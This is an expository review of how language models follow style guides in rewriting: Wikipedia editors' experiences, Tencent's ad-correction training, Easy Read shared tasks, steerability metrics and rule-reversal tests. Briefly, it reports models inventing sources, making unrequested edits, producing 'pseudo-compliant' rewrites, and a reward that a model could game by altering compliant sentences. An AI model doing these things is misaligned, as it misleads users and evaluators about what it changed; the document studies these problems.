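Wikipedia editors describe model text less favourably than the crowdworkers did. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their work. The editors said that the models' text often broke Wikipedia's core policies on neutrality, verifiability and original research. They mentioned invented sources and promotional phrases such as "one of the best". Much of this concerned text that a model had written from scratch, where it has more room to add praise or invent material than when it corrects one sentence. The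 interviews also can't show how often these faults occur.

Experienced editors checked and heavily revised the output, and one received praise for a copyedit that ChatGPT had done. But a newcomer could not tell which parts to remove even after several readings. Side effects therefore do the most harm when the reviewer doesn't yet know the rules.

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 to prohibit using language models to write or rewrite articles (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, *Editorial Alignment*, 2026). The new guideline, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), still lets editors ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after review. It warns that models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

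Ashkinaze and colleagues suggested that people flag biased sentences and models draft the corrections, because GPT-4 was better at correcting bias than at detecting it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, tried the reverse with Tone Check, which it tested in late 2025. A model flags promotional wording while a newcomer is writing, and the newcomer decides how to change it. The foundation has since turned Tone Check on by default at partner wikis. The model can't introduce side effects because it never edits the text, but its false alarms can still lead people to change neutral sentences.

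Enni and colleagues tried to make editors' unwritten standards explicit. They worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot to answer readers' questions from its articles. In a workshop in spring 2026, four senior editors explained how they would correct some of the chatbot's answers, and the group turned their reasons into a list of principles. The editors then corrected new answers in deliberately unsuitable styles, one of them full of emojis, and had to justify every edit with a principle from the list. If no principle supported an edit they thought necessary, they had to revise the list.

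The resulting list had five values, such as "Maintain a neutral and measured tone", and twelve more concrete rules, including bans on emotional judgements, figurative language and addressing the reader directly. The editors managed to state some of these limits only after they saw answers that crossed them. Some rules, such as the one to define essential concepts, still need judgement. The researchers did not measure how well the chatbot followed the list afterwards.

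The same procedure could help settle the dispute over a model's extra edits. Editors would say whether they want each edit and which rule, if any, supports it. If they want a change that no rule supports, the guide has a gap. If they don't want a change and no rule requires it, the change is a side effect. For "claims to treat", they would have to decide which of the two principles takes priority and write that down.

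### Correcting advertisements without rewriting the rest

An advertising platform has a more definite standard, because its moderation system determines which advertisements may run. *R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that corrects the speech and on-screen text of rejected video advertisements. The platform's policies cover claims such as "No.1" and "essential for every woman". The model lists only the sentences to change, each with its replacement, and a program leaves the rest as they were.

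To prepare training examples, the researchers had a language model compare successful and failed corrections. They told the model that a correction must not change compliant content, and asked it to look for "pseudo-compliance", where a rewrite seems to follow the rules but still breaks them, as when "No.1" becomes "First Choice". GPT-4's new description of Mathew Brady has the same fault, and both rewrites would pass if they were scored on removed words.

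The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with rewards. One reward was for passing the platform's violation detector. Another was for making few changes. If an advertisement has $n$ sentences and the model changes $m$ of them, this second reward is

$$R_{\text{edit}}=\begin{cases}1, & m\le 7,\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{m-7}{n-7}, & m>7.\end{cases}$$

The model earned this reward only if the whole text passed the detector, so it gained nothing by leaving a violation in place. A judge model gave a third reward for fluent replacements that kept the advertiser's meaning.

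| Training | Advertisements that comply | Average sentences changed | Fluent and faithful | Comply and are fluent and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 82.6% | 7.7 | 87.5% | 72.2% |
| Reward for compliance | 89.9% | 11.3 | 86.1% | 77.5% |
| Rewards for compliance and few changes | 83.4% | 6.3 | 88.0% | 73.4% |
| All rewards, with compliance trained first | 85.5% | 7.5 | 94.7% | 81.0% |

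When rewarded only for compliance, the model followed the policies most often but changed nearly 50% more sentences than before. Adding the reward for few changes reversed this increase but left more violations. The final version complied less often than the one trained for compliance alone, but more of its advertisements were usable. In a three-day trial on the live platform, advertisers adopted the final version's corrections 21% more often than those of the model trained only on examples.

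The reward for few changes depends on how many sentences the model alters, whether or not they broke a policy. A model could alter several compliant sentences and still receive the full reward if it changed no more than seven sentences in all. As with TAG, an evaluator would also have to count how many compliant sentences the model left unchanged.

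## Plain-language rules and whether readers understand the result

Tencent's corrections succeed if the platform accepts the advertisement. A council's rewrite of a public notice can follow the style guide and still fail, because people have to understand the notice and act on it.

Many public bodies use *plain language*, a way of writing for a broad audience in everyday words, short sentences and the active voice. *Easy Read* is a stricter form for people with intellectual disabilities or reading difficulties. *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026) lists Easy Read's typical features, including very common words, one idea per sentence, bulleted lists and plenty of visual examples.

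The international standard for plain language, ISO 24495-1 (2023), sets general principles for any language. One is that readers should find a text easy to understand and use. Spain's Easy Read standard, UNE 153101 EX (2018), covers wording and layout and requires that people with intellectual disabilities check the text. Inclusion Europe and the library federation IFLA publish their own Easy Read guidelines. But anyone can call a text Easy Read, because the term has no legal protection.

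### Guidelines as prompts and as correction cycles

CLEARS 2025 was a *shared task*, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. ODESIA's *CLEAR-2025* (2025) describes the data as 3,000 news articles from municipalities in the Spanish province of Alicante, each with a plain-language version and an Easy Read version that experts had validated. Teams developed their systems using 2,400 articles with these versions, then rewrote about 600 new ones. They could enter a plain-language subtask, an Easy Read subtask or both. According to ODESIA's *CLEARS 2025*, Easy Read entries had to follow the Spanish standard.

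Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego (2025), in *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025*, put about 15 guidelines directly into the prompt for Gemma 3, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The guidelines included these:

- Do not use semicolons.
- Avoid the passive voice.
- Include only one main idea in each sentence.
- Use the same word throughout for the same thing.
- Use the present tense where possible, and avoid conditionals.
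- Use affirmative sentences, except for simple prohibitions.

The team also added instructions whenever it noticed a new kind of error. For example, an early rewrite changed "2000 people" to "many people", so the team told the model in later prompts not to paraphrase numbers.

Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles*, had Llama 3.1 8B correct its own drafts:

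1. The model writes a first version.
2. It receives the original article, its draft, the guidelines and five example adaptations. It lists any faults and writes a corrected version.
3. A program calculates the new version's readability and its similarity to the original article. If the average of the two has risen, the new version replaces the draft.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed five cycles.

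In step 3, the program doesn't check whether the correction fixed the fault the model listed. If the model explains a technical term, as the guidelines require, the longer sentence may lower the readability score, and the program may then discard the correction.

The two teams' rules also conflict. In their first Easy Read prompt, Calleja and colleagues told the model to replace percentages and complicated figures with phrases such as "more than". A rewrite that followed this rule would break CardiffNLP's rule on numbers.

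### How CLEARS scored the entries

The organisers measured similarity to the experts' version in two ways. One compared the words in the two texts, and the other compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The organisers averaged the two results. For readability, they used the Fernández-Huerta index, a Spanish formula from 1959. If $s$ is the average number of syllables per word and $w$ the average number of words per sentence, its usual form is

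$$\text{FH}=206.84-60\,s-1.02\,w.$$

A higher score means an easier text. Calleja and colleagues ranked the entries by the average of similarity, multiplied by 100, and readability:

| Subtask | Team | Similarity | Readability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Vicomtech (Calleja and colleagues) | 0.70 | 82.98 | 76.5 |
| Plain language | CardiffNLP | 0.70 | 78.81 | 74.4 |
| Plain language | HULAT-UC3M | 0.75 | 69.72 | 72.4 |
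| Plain language | NIL-UCM | 0.71 | 70.42 | 70.7 |
| Easy Read | UR | 0.70 | 85.12 | 77.6 |
| Easy Read | Vicomtech | 0.66 | 85.44 | 75.7 |
| Easy Read | CardiffNLP | 0.71 | 77.85 | 74.4 |
| Easy Read | NIL-UCM | 0.72 | 69.40 | 70.7 |
| Easy Read | UNED-INEDA | 0.68 | 72.39 | 70.2 |

Their paper prints 79.49 as the average for Vicomtech's plain-language entry, but the entry's two scores average 76.49. The ranking also depends on weighting the two measures equally. In each subtask, the team with the highest similarity had the lowest readability.

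The HULAT-UC3M team had deliberately aimed for similarity to the experts' versions. Moreno, Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues (2025) explain in *HULAT-UC3M @ CLEARS2025 Subtask 1* that the organisers had not said how they would weight the measures. The team could have written clearer texts with its usual methods, but those texts would have been less similar to the experts'.

### What the scores miss

Neither measure gives a verdict on any single rule. Cutting the average sentence from 24 words to 20 raises the readability index by about four points, whether the model splits sentences at a sensible place or just deletes information. Some rules can even lower the index when a model obeys them:

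| Rule | Likely effect of obeying it on the index |
|---|---|
| No semicolons | Higher if a full stop replaces the semicolon, unchanged if a comma does |
| No passive voice | Depends on which version is shorter |
| One main idea per sentence | Usually higher, because sentences become shorter |
| Same word for the same thing | Lower if the repeated word is long |
| Explain technical terms | Often lower, because the explanation adds words |

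Similarity is no better at detecting whether a model followed the guidelines. Ayesh and colleagues tested Gemma 3 on 200 items, with and without the guidelines in an English prompt. Average similarity to the experts' versions, measured with embeddings, was 0.805 with the guidelines and 0.800 without. The guidelines may have had little effect, or they may have changed things that the measure can't detect, such as punctuation. Counting semicolons and passives in both sets of rewrites would have helped show which. The team acknowledges that the measures also don't cover layout or line breaks, both of which matter in Easy Read.

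The experts' versions may not be reliable examples of the rules. Calleja and colleagues counted an average of 19.6 words per sentence in the experts' Easy Read versions, almost the same as in their plain-language versions (20.0) and well above the 15-word limit in the team's own Easy Read prompt. Moreno and colleagues found no clear evidence that the plain-language versions followed the ISO standard. One source article invited people to a programme of activities and referred them to attached documents for details. The expert's version listed the dates and libraries, which a model could have included only by inventing them.

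Readability scores depend on the program that calculates them. Ayesh and colleagues' own program gave their plain-language entry 91.7, while the organisers gave it 78.8. This difference of about 13 points is as large as the gap between the first and last teams in that subtask. The programs probably differ in how they count syllables or split text into sentences, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

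An example from Calleja and colleagues shows that a rewrite can score better even though it gives readers wrong information. The original article announced a swimming championship from 29 June to 3 July. The model's first draft had the right dates, but after the correction cycles the text said "del 29 al 3 de julio" ("from the 29th to 3 July"). Dropping "de junio" ("of June") shortened the sentence, and the program accepted the version with the mistake.

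### Profiling the effects of a prompt

*Profiling German Text Simplification with Model-Fingerprints* (Klöser, Beele and Kraft, 2026) replaces the single readability score with 23 measures. Some come from LanguageTool, a grammar and style checker, for which the researchers wrote rules against features such as the passive voice. Others estimate whether the rewrite contradicts the original and how much of the original's content it keeps, or measure the length of its sentences.

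If $R_w$ is the share of words that break no simplicity rule and $R_{sc}$ the share of clauses that break none, the rule score is

$$S=\left(\frac{2}{\frac{1}{R_w}+\frac{1}{R_{sc}}}\right)^2.$$

With 90% of words and 80% of clauses free of violations, the score is 0.72. This score is closer to a rule-by-rule check than the Spanish index, but it still combines all the rules into one number. LanguageTool identifies each violation, so a developer could use the same data to report an adherence rate for each rule.

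The researchers also checked how often 10,000 excerpts from German Wikipedia broke the rules. In 85% of them, at least one sentence was too long, but only 10% broke the rule on negation and 3% the rule on technical terms. The researchers therefore selected test excerpts that included the rarer faults. This reduces the number of rewrites that pass a rule only because the original already followed it.

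Gemma models of three sizes rewrote 826 excerpts under six prompts, giving 14,868 texts. A simple classifier then tried to identify the type of prompt behind each text, using either all 23 measures or only six related to length. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Prompt | All measures | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the text, with little guidance | 39.1% | 35.2% |
| Simplify it for a given audience | 48.2% | 0% |
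| Preserve the content | 67.1% | 61.1% |
| Follow a list of language rules | 64.6% | 62.4% |

For the prompt with language rules, length alone was almost as informative as all the features together, so the rules' most recognisable effect was on length. The models may have followed other rules too. This prompt produced the shortest sentences, but the prompt that named an audience produced better readability scores, perhaps because the words were simpler. No readers took part in the study, so it shows that the prompts had different effects, but not which texts people would understand best.

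### Training a model to make certain kinds of edit

Rules about the finished text don't specify how a model should produce it. A model can simplify a difficult passage by replacing words, splitting sentences or deleting details. A teacher who wants advanced learners to meet new vocabulary may prefer replacing words. In *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025) call such a preference an *edit policy* and train small models to follow one.

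The researchers wrote four policies for people learning a second language. For single sentences, one policy favours simpler words and otherwise stays close to the original, while another also allows splitting the sentence and deleting parts of it. When a sentence said that a bassist "quit" a band, a model trained on the first policy changed the verb to "left" and kept one sentence. Under the second policy, the rewrite had two sentences and shortened "studio album" to "album". For whole documents, one policy emphasises simpler words and the other adds explanations.

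Four models rewrote each source text, and a judge model picked the rewrites that followed the policy best and worst. The researchers assumed that people would find it hard to describe the right mix of edits for a document, so they gave the judge an example document for comparison. They trained small models to prefer the rewrites judged best. This training required no human-written rewrites, but if the judge applied the policy wrongly, the trained models would learn its errors.

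The table gives the make-up of the edits under the policy that favours simpler words, on documents that experts had simplified for learners of English:

| Writer | Word edits | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 26.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 15.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 24.7% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 24.2% | 43.8% |
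| GPT-5 (August 2025), prompt without examples | 37.3% | 25.7% |

Training moved both small models much closer to the experts' mix. Adding examples to the prompt was less reliable and made Llama's mix worse. On a separate test of replacing words in single sentences, the trained models scored 43.3 to 43.9 for similarity to human edits, while GPT-5 scored at most 42.2.

The trained models made a similar mix of edits to the experts', but often changed different words. Their word edits overlapped with the experts' at an F1 of only 0.22 to 0.24, slightly below GPT-5's 0.26 to 0.27, although GPT-5's mix was further from the experts'. For added explanations, their F1 was only 0.08 to 0.09. As with the Wikipedia corrections, some of the mismatch may be harmless, because each document had only one expert version. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the policies help learners.

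### An experiment with 4,563 readers

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025) tested how well readers understood simplified text, though they did not test a style guide. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify 31 passages from six areas, including medical research, law and finance. Two judge models rated readability and faithfulness to the original, while another model improved the prompt over 824 rounds.

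The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both. Half of the groups could look back at the text while answering questions. The researchers wrote two questions for each passage, with five possible answers each, without seeing the simplified versions. Participants also rated their confidence and how easy they found the task, as a simple measure of *cognitive load*, or mental effort.

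| Outcome, with the text still visible | Change with simplified text | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all areas | +3.9 points (44.3% to 48.2%) | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| Correct answers, medical research | +14.6 points | 8.7 to 20.6 |
| Ease, on a five-point scale | +0.33 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| Confidence, on a five-point scale | +0.24 | 0.21 to 0.27 |

Overall, simplification produced about one more correct answer for every 26 questions. The gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text. It was larger for medical research, where the originals were especially hard, and ranged from 3.5 to 5.5 points for finance, technology and law. Confidence also rose for literature and biology, where Guidroz and colleagues do not highlight a gain in correct answers. They warn against using confidence as a substitute for comprehension, because readers can feel surer of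 a text without understanding it better.

The participants were not typical Easy Read users. The researchers excluded people who did not use English as a primary language and people with a background in the subject. Of the participants, 86% were very or extremely confident in understanding complex English. They were paid to answer and had no particular need for the information, which may have lowered scores in every group.

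Since the experiment compared whole texts, it can't show which changes helped. For example, there was a gain of 28 points on a question about the cause of chronic liver disease. In the simplified passage, the sentence with the answer has 31 words and several ideas, so it would break the rules in most plain-language guides. But it replaces "alterations in hepatic and organ-related metabolic processes" with more familiar wording and explains what "metabolic" means. Shorter sentences might have helped even more. This was one of the three largest gains among 62 questions, so part of it may be luck.

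### Whether the rules themselves work

Plain-language rules are a reasonable proxy for clarity because specialists have refined them over years of practice, and checking them takes far less work than testing every notice on readers. The Google experiment gives the rules some indirect support, because its rewrites used familiar words and explained technical terms, as many guides require.

Bott, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts*, report that little research has examined whether Easy Read guidelines work. Their corpus also shows that practice varies considerably. Seven experienced translators simplified texts on politics and public participation, using matched lists of rules for three languages, and recorded which rules they applied.

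| Language | Words per segment, original | Words per segment, Easy Read | Most frequently recorded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 33.0 | 8.4 | Separate ideas with line or paragraph breaks |
| Italian | 32.0 | 17.0 | Use common verbs |
| Catalan | 41.3 | 35.3 | Choose familiar words |

A segment is a sentence or a line, so layout accounts for part of the difference. The Catalan translators did not put each idea on its own line, and Bott and colleagues are adding those breaks. Even so, Spanish readers are unlikely to need segments a quarter as long as those Catalan readers need. The differences seem to reflect editorial traditions more than findings about comprehension.

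A text can also follow the rules and remain unclear, as in this invented sentence from a council's notice:

> The office gives a discount to the parent of a child with a card.

The sentence has 14 words, one main idea, an active verb in the present tense and no semicolon. Its words are common, it contains no negation, and it uses no word for two different things. It follows all six rules quoted from CardiffNLP's list and stays within the 15-word limit in Calleja and colleagues' Easy Read prompt. But a parent can't tell whether the card must belong to the parent or the child. Asking a few readers "Who needs a card?" would reveal the problem. The council could then write "The child must have a card" as a separate sentence.

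Calleja and colleagues' examples contain a similar gap between a rule and its purpose. Their Easy Read guidelines recommend ending a text with a list of any difficult words that remain in it. The corrected version of an article about a family concert ends with definitions of "orchestra", "multi-instrumentalist" and "narrator", but none of these words remain in the text above the list. A program that only looked for a list of definitions would pass this version. The version also no longer mentions the auditorium where the concert takes place. The only building it names is the theatre that sells the tickets, so a reader could go to the wrong place.

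### Testing the text on its readers

The Spanish standard guards against such failures by requiring people with intellectual disabilities to validate Easy Read texts. Moreno and Martínez extend this idea to rewrites by language models. Their checklist pairs each group of rules with a test on people, using comprehension questions for vocabulary, reading times for sentence structure, and success at finding information for layout. The choice of readers matters because the word that satisfies "use a simpler word" can differ from one reader to another. Moreno and Martínez describe an earlier study in which 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities judged simpler synonyms for difficult words. The older adults rejected every suggestion in 16.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the people with intellectual disabilities.

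The checklist counts a text as compliant if it satisfies at least four of six dimensions. One of the six is preserving essential information, so a rewrite could pass even if it left some out. For a public notice, it would be safer to make that dimension compulsory and have readers answer questions about the facts they need, such as the date, place and conditions.

Validating one notice doesn't show whether a particular rule helps in general. To test a rule, researchers could write two versions of many texts that differ only in whether they follow it, randomly assign readers to one version, and compare their answers. If the rule raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, as the whole simplification did in the Google experiment, researchers would need about 2,600 independent answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. A rule with half that effect would need about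 four times as many. The German studies that Guidroz and colleagues cite had only 18 participants with intellectual disabilities. Researchers could more realistically begin by testing several related rules together, such as those on sentence structure, and test them separately only if together they improve comprehension.

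## Whether following the rules shows that the model can be controlled

Text that follows a rule can help readers even if the rule had no influence on the model, which might have written the same text without it. An adherence rate measures how often a model's output follows the rules under one set of instructions. *Controllability* is how much the output changes as instructed when the instructions change, so measuring it requires at least two sets of instructions.

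### A rewrite as a movement

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured how well models can be controlled when they rewrite text. They used formulas to calculate four features of each text before and after a model rewrote it: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each feature has a scale from 0 to 1, which covers the middle 95% of the texts they collected. Reading difficulty runs from US school grade 2.8 to grade 12.9, and length from 78 to 1,509 words.

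Each text therefore has a position in a space with four dimensions. Let $z_0$ be the position of the source text, $z^*$ the position the user requests and $\hat z$ the position of the rewrite. The *steering error* is the distance between what the user requested and what the model produced:

$$\text{steering error}=\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert .$$

Suppose a text is at (0.5, 0.5) for reading difficulty and formality. The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.8, 0.5), and the rewrite ends up at (0.7, 0.7). The reading level has risen from about grade 8 to grade 10 instead of grade 11, and the text has also become more formal. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.22$.

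The error has two parts. *Miscalibration* is the gap between how far the text moved in the requested direction and how far it was supposed to move, here 0.1. *Side effects* are movement in any other direction, here 0.2. To make requests of different sizes comparable, Chang and colleagues divide miscalibration by the distance requested, which gives $0.1/0.3=0.33$. They divide side effects by the distance the text actually moved, which gives $0.2/0.28=0.71$. The side-effect score ranges from 0, when the text moved only along the requested line, to 1, when none of its movement was along that line.

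A pass/fail check would lose most of this information. If the rule were "write at grade 11", the rewrite would fail, as would one that left the text at grade 8, and the check would not detect the change in formality.

### Rare requests

People often ask chatbots to make a text more formal and longer, but seldom more formal and shorter. A test built from records of real chats therefore contains few requests for unusual combinations, and a model can do well on it by changing features together in the usual way. Chang and colleagues instead sampled requests evenly across the range of possible changes. They took 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and screen synopses, and wrote 32 requests for each. Every request changed three of the four features by 0.1 to 0.7.

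The prompts described the size of each change in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The researchers scored the rewrites in the same bands, so a model didn't lose marks for failing to guess an exact number.

The tested models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have since replaced them all. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for positions chosen at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased with size. The lowest median in the Llama family was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, so at least half of its rewrites moved further away from the requested line than along it.

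Some of this movement comes from requested changes made in the wrong proportions. When a request covers three features, the requested line represents a particular mix of changes. A model that gets the length right but makes the text far too formal has left the line, even though the user asked for both changes. The score is easier to interpret when the user asks for only one change, because any movement off the line is then a change the user didn't ask for.

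The models also tended to change features together. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 for requests to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions.

Telling a model to change nothing else reduced side effects under some prompts, but they remained severe. Choosing the best of several attempts worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median steering error (0.404) than any model had with one attempt. So the model could produce better rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first attempt.

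### What training improved

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, using requests to change either reading difficulty or formality. They tested it on 64 new texts with 16 requests each. The table shows averages for different rewards:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
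| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded only for the right amount of change | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded only for avoiding side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for a low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole steering error reduced that error by 60%, but side effects rose slightly. This comparison slightly favors the untrained model, which had few side effects partly because it did very little. It returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which causes no side effects, and its miscalibration of 0.986 is about what a model would score by copying every text. The model stopped copying texts after training.

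The researchers also tested the trained model on requests to change both features, which it had not seen in training. Before training, side effects were worse when the two changes went in opposite directions (0.330) than in the same direction (0.216). After training, this gap almost disappeared, mainly because the model did worse on the easier same-direction requests (0.322), while it improved only slightly on the opposite-direction ones (0.317). Chang and colleagues nevertheless take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the features more independently.

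Some of the changes in the scores also come more from the formulas than from the text. In one example, the trained model made a news story less formal by adding words such as "totally" and "like". This lowered the formality score by 17 points, but the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. The reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although few readers would find the chatty version almost three grades harder.

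Studies that measured only readability have had similar results. According to *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), models can move a text towards a requested reading level, but they often miss the target and change the meaning.

### The effect of a rule

Most style rules ask for a particular form instead of a position on a scale, but an evaluator can still compare what a model writes with and without them. Let $A_j^{\text{with}}$ be the adherence rate for rule $j$ when the rule is in the prompt, and $A_j^{\text{without}}$ the rate when someone has removed it. The *effect* of the rule is

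$$E_j=A_j^{\text{with}}-A_j^{\text{without}}.$$

Both rates come from the same source texts and the same check, but in one condition the model never saw the rule. The rule should apply to every text, because any text it doesn't apply to counts as a success in both conditions, which makes the effect look smaller.

Suppose a publisher follows AP style and wants small numbers in words. It has 1,000 drafts, each with a number such as "5 offices". With the rule in the prompt, the model writes the number as a word in 980 rewrites, an adherence rate of 98%. Without the rule, it does so in 970. The difference is one percentage point, so nearly all of the 98% comes from the model's habits. If the two conditions used separate sets of 1,000 drafts, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, and the rule might have had no effect. Models' habits could also explain the near-perfect rates for positive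 language in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*.

The evaluator should remove only the rule under test from the guide. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) uses this approach for training, removing one requirement at a time from a prompt and calculating how much less likely the same answer becomes. The paper rejects testing each requirement alone, because how a model meets one requirement can depend on the others.

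Removing one rule at a time can also be misleading if two rules overlap. A guide might say "write short sentences" and also "use no more than 20 words per sentence". Removing either rule may change little because the other still applies. An editor who concluded that both were useless and deleted them could end up with long sentences. The evaluator should also remove overlapping rules together.

### Reversing the rule

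A small effect doesn't prove that a model ignores a rule. If a model already writes small numbers as words 97% of the time, the rule can add at most three points. To find out whether the model responds to the rule, the evaluator can replace it with its opposite. For numbers, the opposite is a real rule, since AWS style requires numerals where AP style requires words. The table shows invented results for two models:

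| Instruction about small numbers | Model A, numbers in words | Model B, numbers in words |
|---|---|---|
| Write them in words | 98% | 98% |
| No instruction | 97% | 97% |
| Write them in numerals | 4% | 88% |

The models have the same adherence rate, and the rule has the same effect on both. But reversing the rule changes model A's output by 94 points and model B's by only 10. Model A follows whichever rule it is given, while model B mostly writes numbers in words regardless of the prompt. A publisher that uses AP style would not notice the difference until a client wanted numerals.

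*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same idea to personality traits and opinions. The researchers recorded how six models answered before any steering, then tried to push each trait in both directions. Some models were already so close to one end of the scale that prompts could hardly move them further that way. The models also tended to move more easily in the negative direction than the positive one, which a test in one direction would have missed.

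The opposite of a rule has to be about as easy to follow as the rule. A model can follow a ban on semicolons by leaving them out, but any writer would find it difficult to put one in every sentence. A model that failed to do so would show only that the second task is harder. Pairs of conventions that publishers use, such as writing numbers as words or as numerals, make a better test. Unusual opposites can instead test whether a model can go against what it learned in training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) was designed to test this with instructions that contradict common training conventions.

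### GuideBench and edited rules

Organisations sometimes reverse their own rules, as the AP did in 2014 when it began spelling out state names. *GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on guidelines that change. It has 1,272 tasks, such as deciding whether two online listings are for the same product. In one example, "sugar-free" and "zero-sugar" chocolate are different products under a guideline based on the legal definitions, but the same product under an updated guideline that treats the terms as interchangeable. The researchers made changes like this by having a language model edit a rule so that the right answer flipped.

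Diao and colleagues tested 18 models, all since replaced by newer ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, at 87.3%, followed by GPT-4o at 86.5%. But they gave no separate score for the edited rules, so these figures don't show how often a model changed its answer when the rule changed.

They did measure a baseline without rules, by giving GPT-4o the same tasks without the guidelines. The number of tasks in each category is consistent with their published percentages:

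| Category | Tasks | With guidelines | Without guidelines | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a summary | 58 | 82.8% | 69.0% | 13.8 |
| Matching products | 442 | 84.8% | 74.7% | 10.2 |
| Coupon arithmetic | 52 | 13.5% | 7.7% | 5.8 |
| Customer-service chats | 180 | 100% | 95.6% | 4.4 |
| Auditing | 230 | 96.5% | 94.8% | 1.7 |
| Relevance of a text | 192 | 81.3% | 80.2% | 1.0 |
| Detecting made-up content | 118 | 94.9% | 94.1% | 0.8 |
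| **All** | 1,272 | 86.5% | 80.9% | 5.6 |

GPT-4o gave 71 more correct answers with the guidelines than without them, 45 of them in matching products. In detecting made-up content, it was right 95% of the time with the guidelines, but that was only one more correct answer out of 118 than without them. The guidelines had a larger effect in coupon arithmetic, where GPT-4o did very badly, than in some categories where it was nearly always right.

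The baseline also limits how much the overall score can depend on edited rules. Without the guidelines, the two tasks in a flipped pair look the same to the model, so if it answers consistently, it can get only one of them right. GPT-4o got 81% of all tasks right without the guidelines, so at most about 38% of the tasks can belong to such pairs. A stricter test would contain only pairs and give credit only when both answers were right. A model that ignored the rules would then score zero, compared with the 50% it could get if each answer counted separately.

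None of the tasks required rewriting. Even for summaries, the model had to choose the best of several options. But the same design would work for a style guide. The evaluator would give the model each draft twice, once with each version of a rule, and count how many drafts it rewrote in the required form both times.

### Changes nobody requested

The baseline without rules depends on how a model changes a text by default, and these defaults can be strong. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories in March 2026. Each model rewrote each story with three different prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. One prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was only to rewrite it, and the third was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

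The study measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the number of commas. Given the general request to improve the story, all three models changed all 13 features by a statistically significant amount, and they changed each feature in the same direction. Contractions such as "don't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

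With 300 pairs of texts, even a small change can be statistically significant, so the size of the changes is more informative than the count of 39. The table gives the average size as Cohen's *d*, which is the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite only | Improve but preserve the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
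| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| **Average** | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Leaving out the word "improve" made almost no difference on average, so the models weren't making the changes just because they were asked for better prose. Asking them to preserve the voice made the changes about a third smaller. That instruction had more effect on what the models tended to add, such as emotional words, than on what they tended to remove. For example, the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10 to 15%.

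These habits affect how closely a model appears to follow a style guide. The models remove some contractions anyway, so the same model could seem to follow a guide that bans contractions but not one that encourages them. All three prompts also invited changes, so the results don't show how much the models would alter if they had to apply a list of rules and leave everything else alone.

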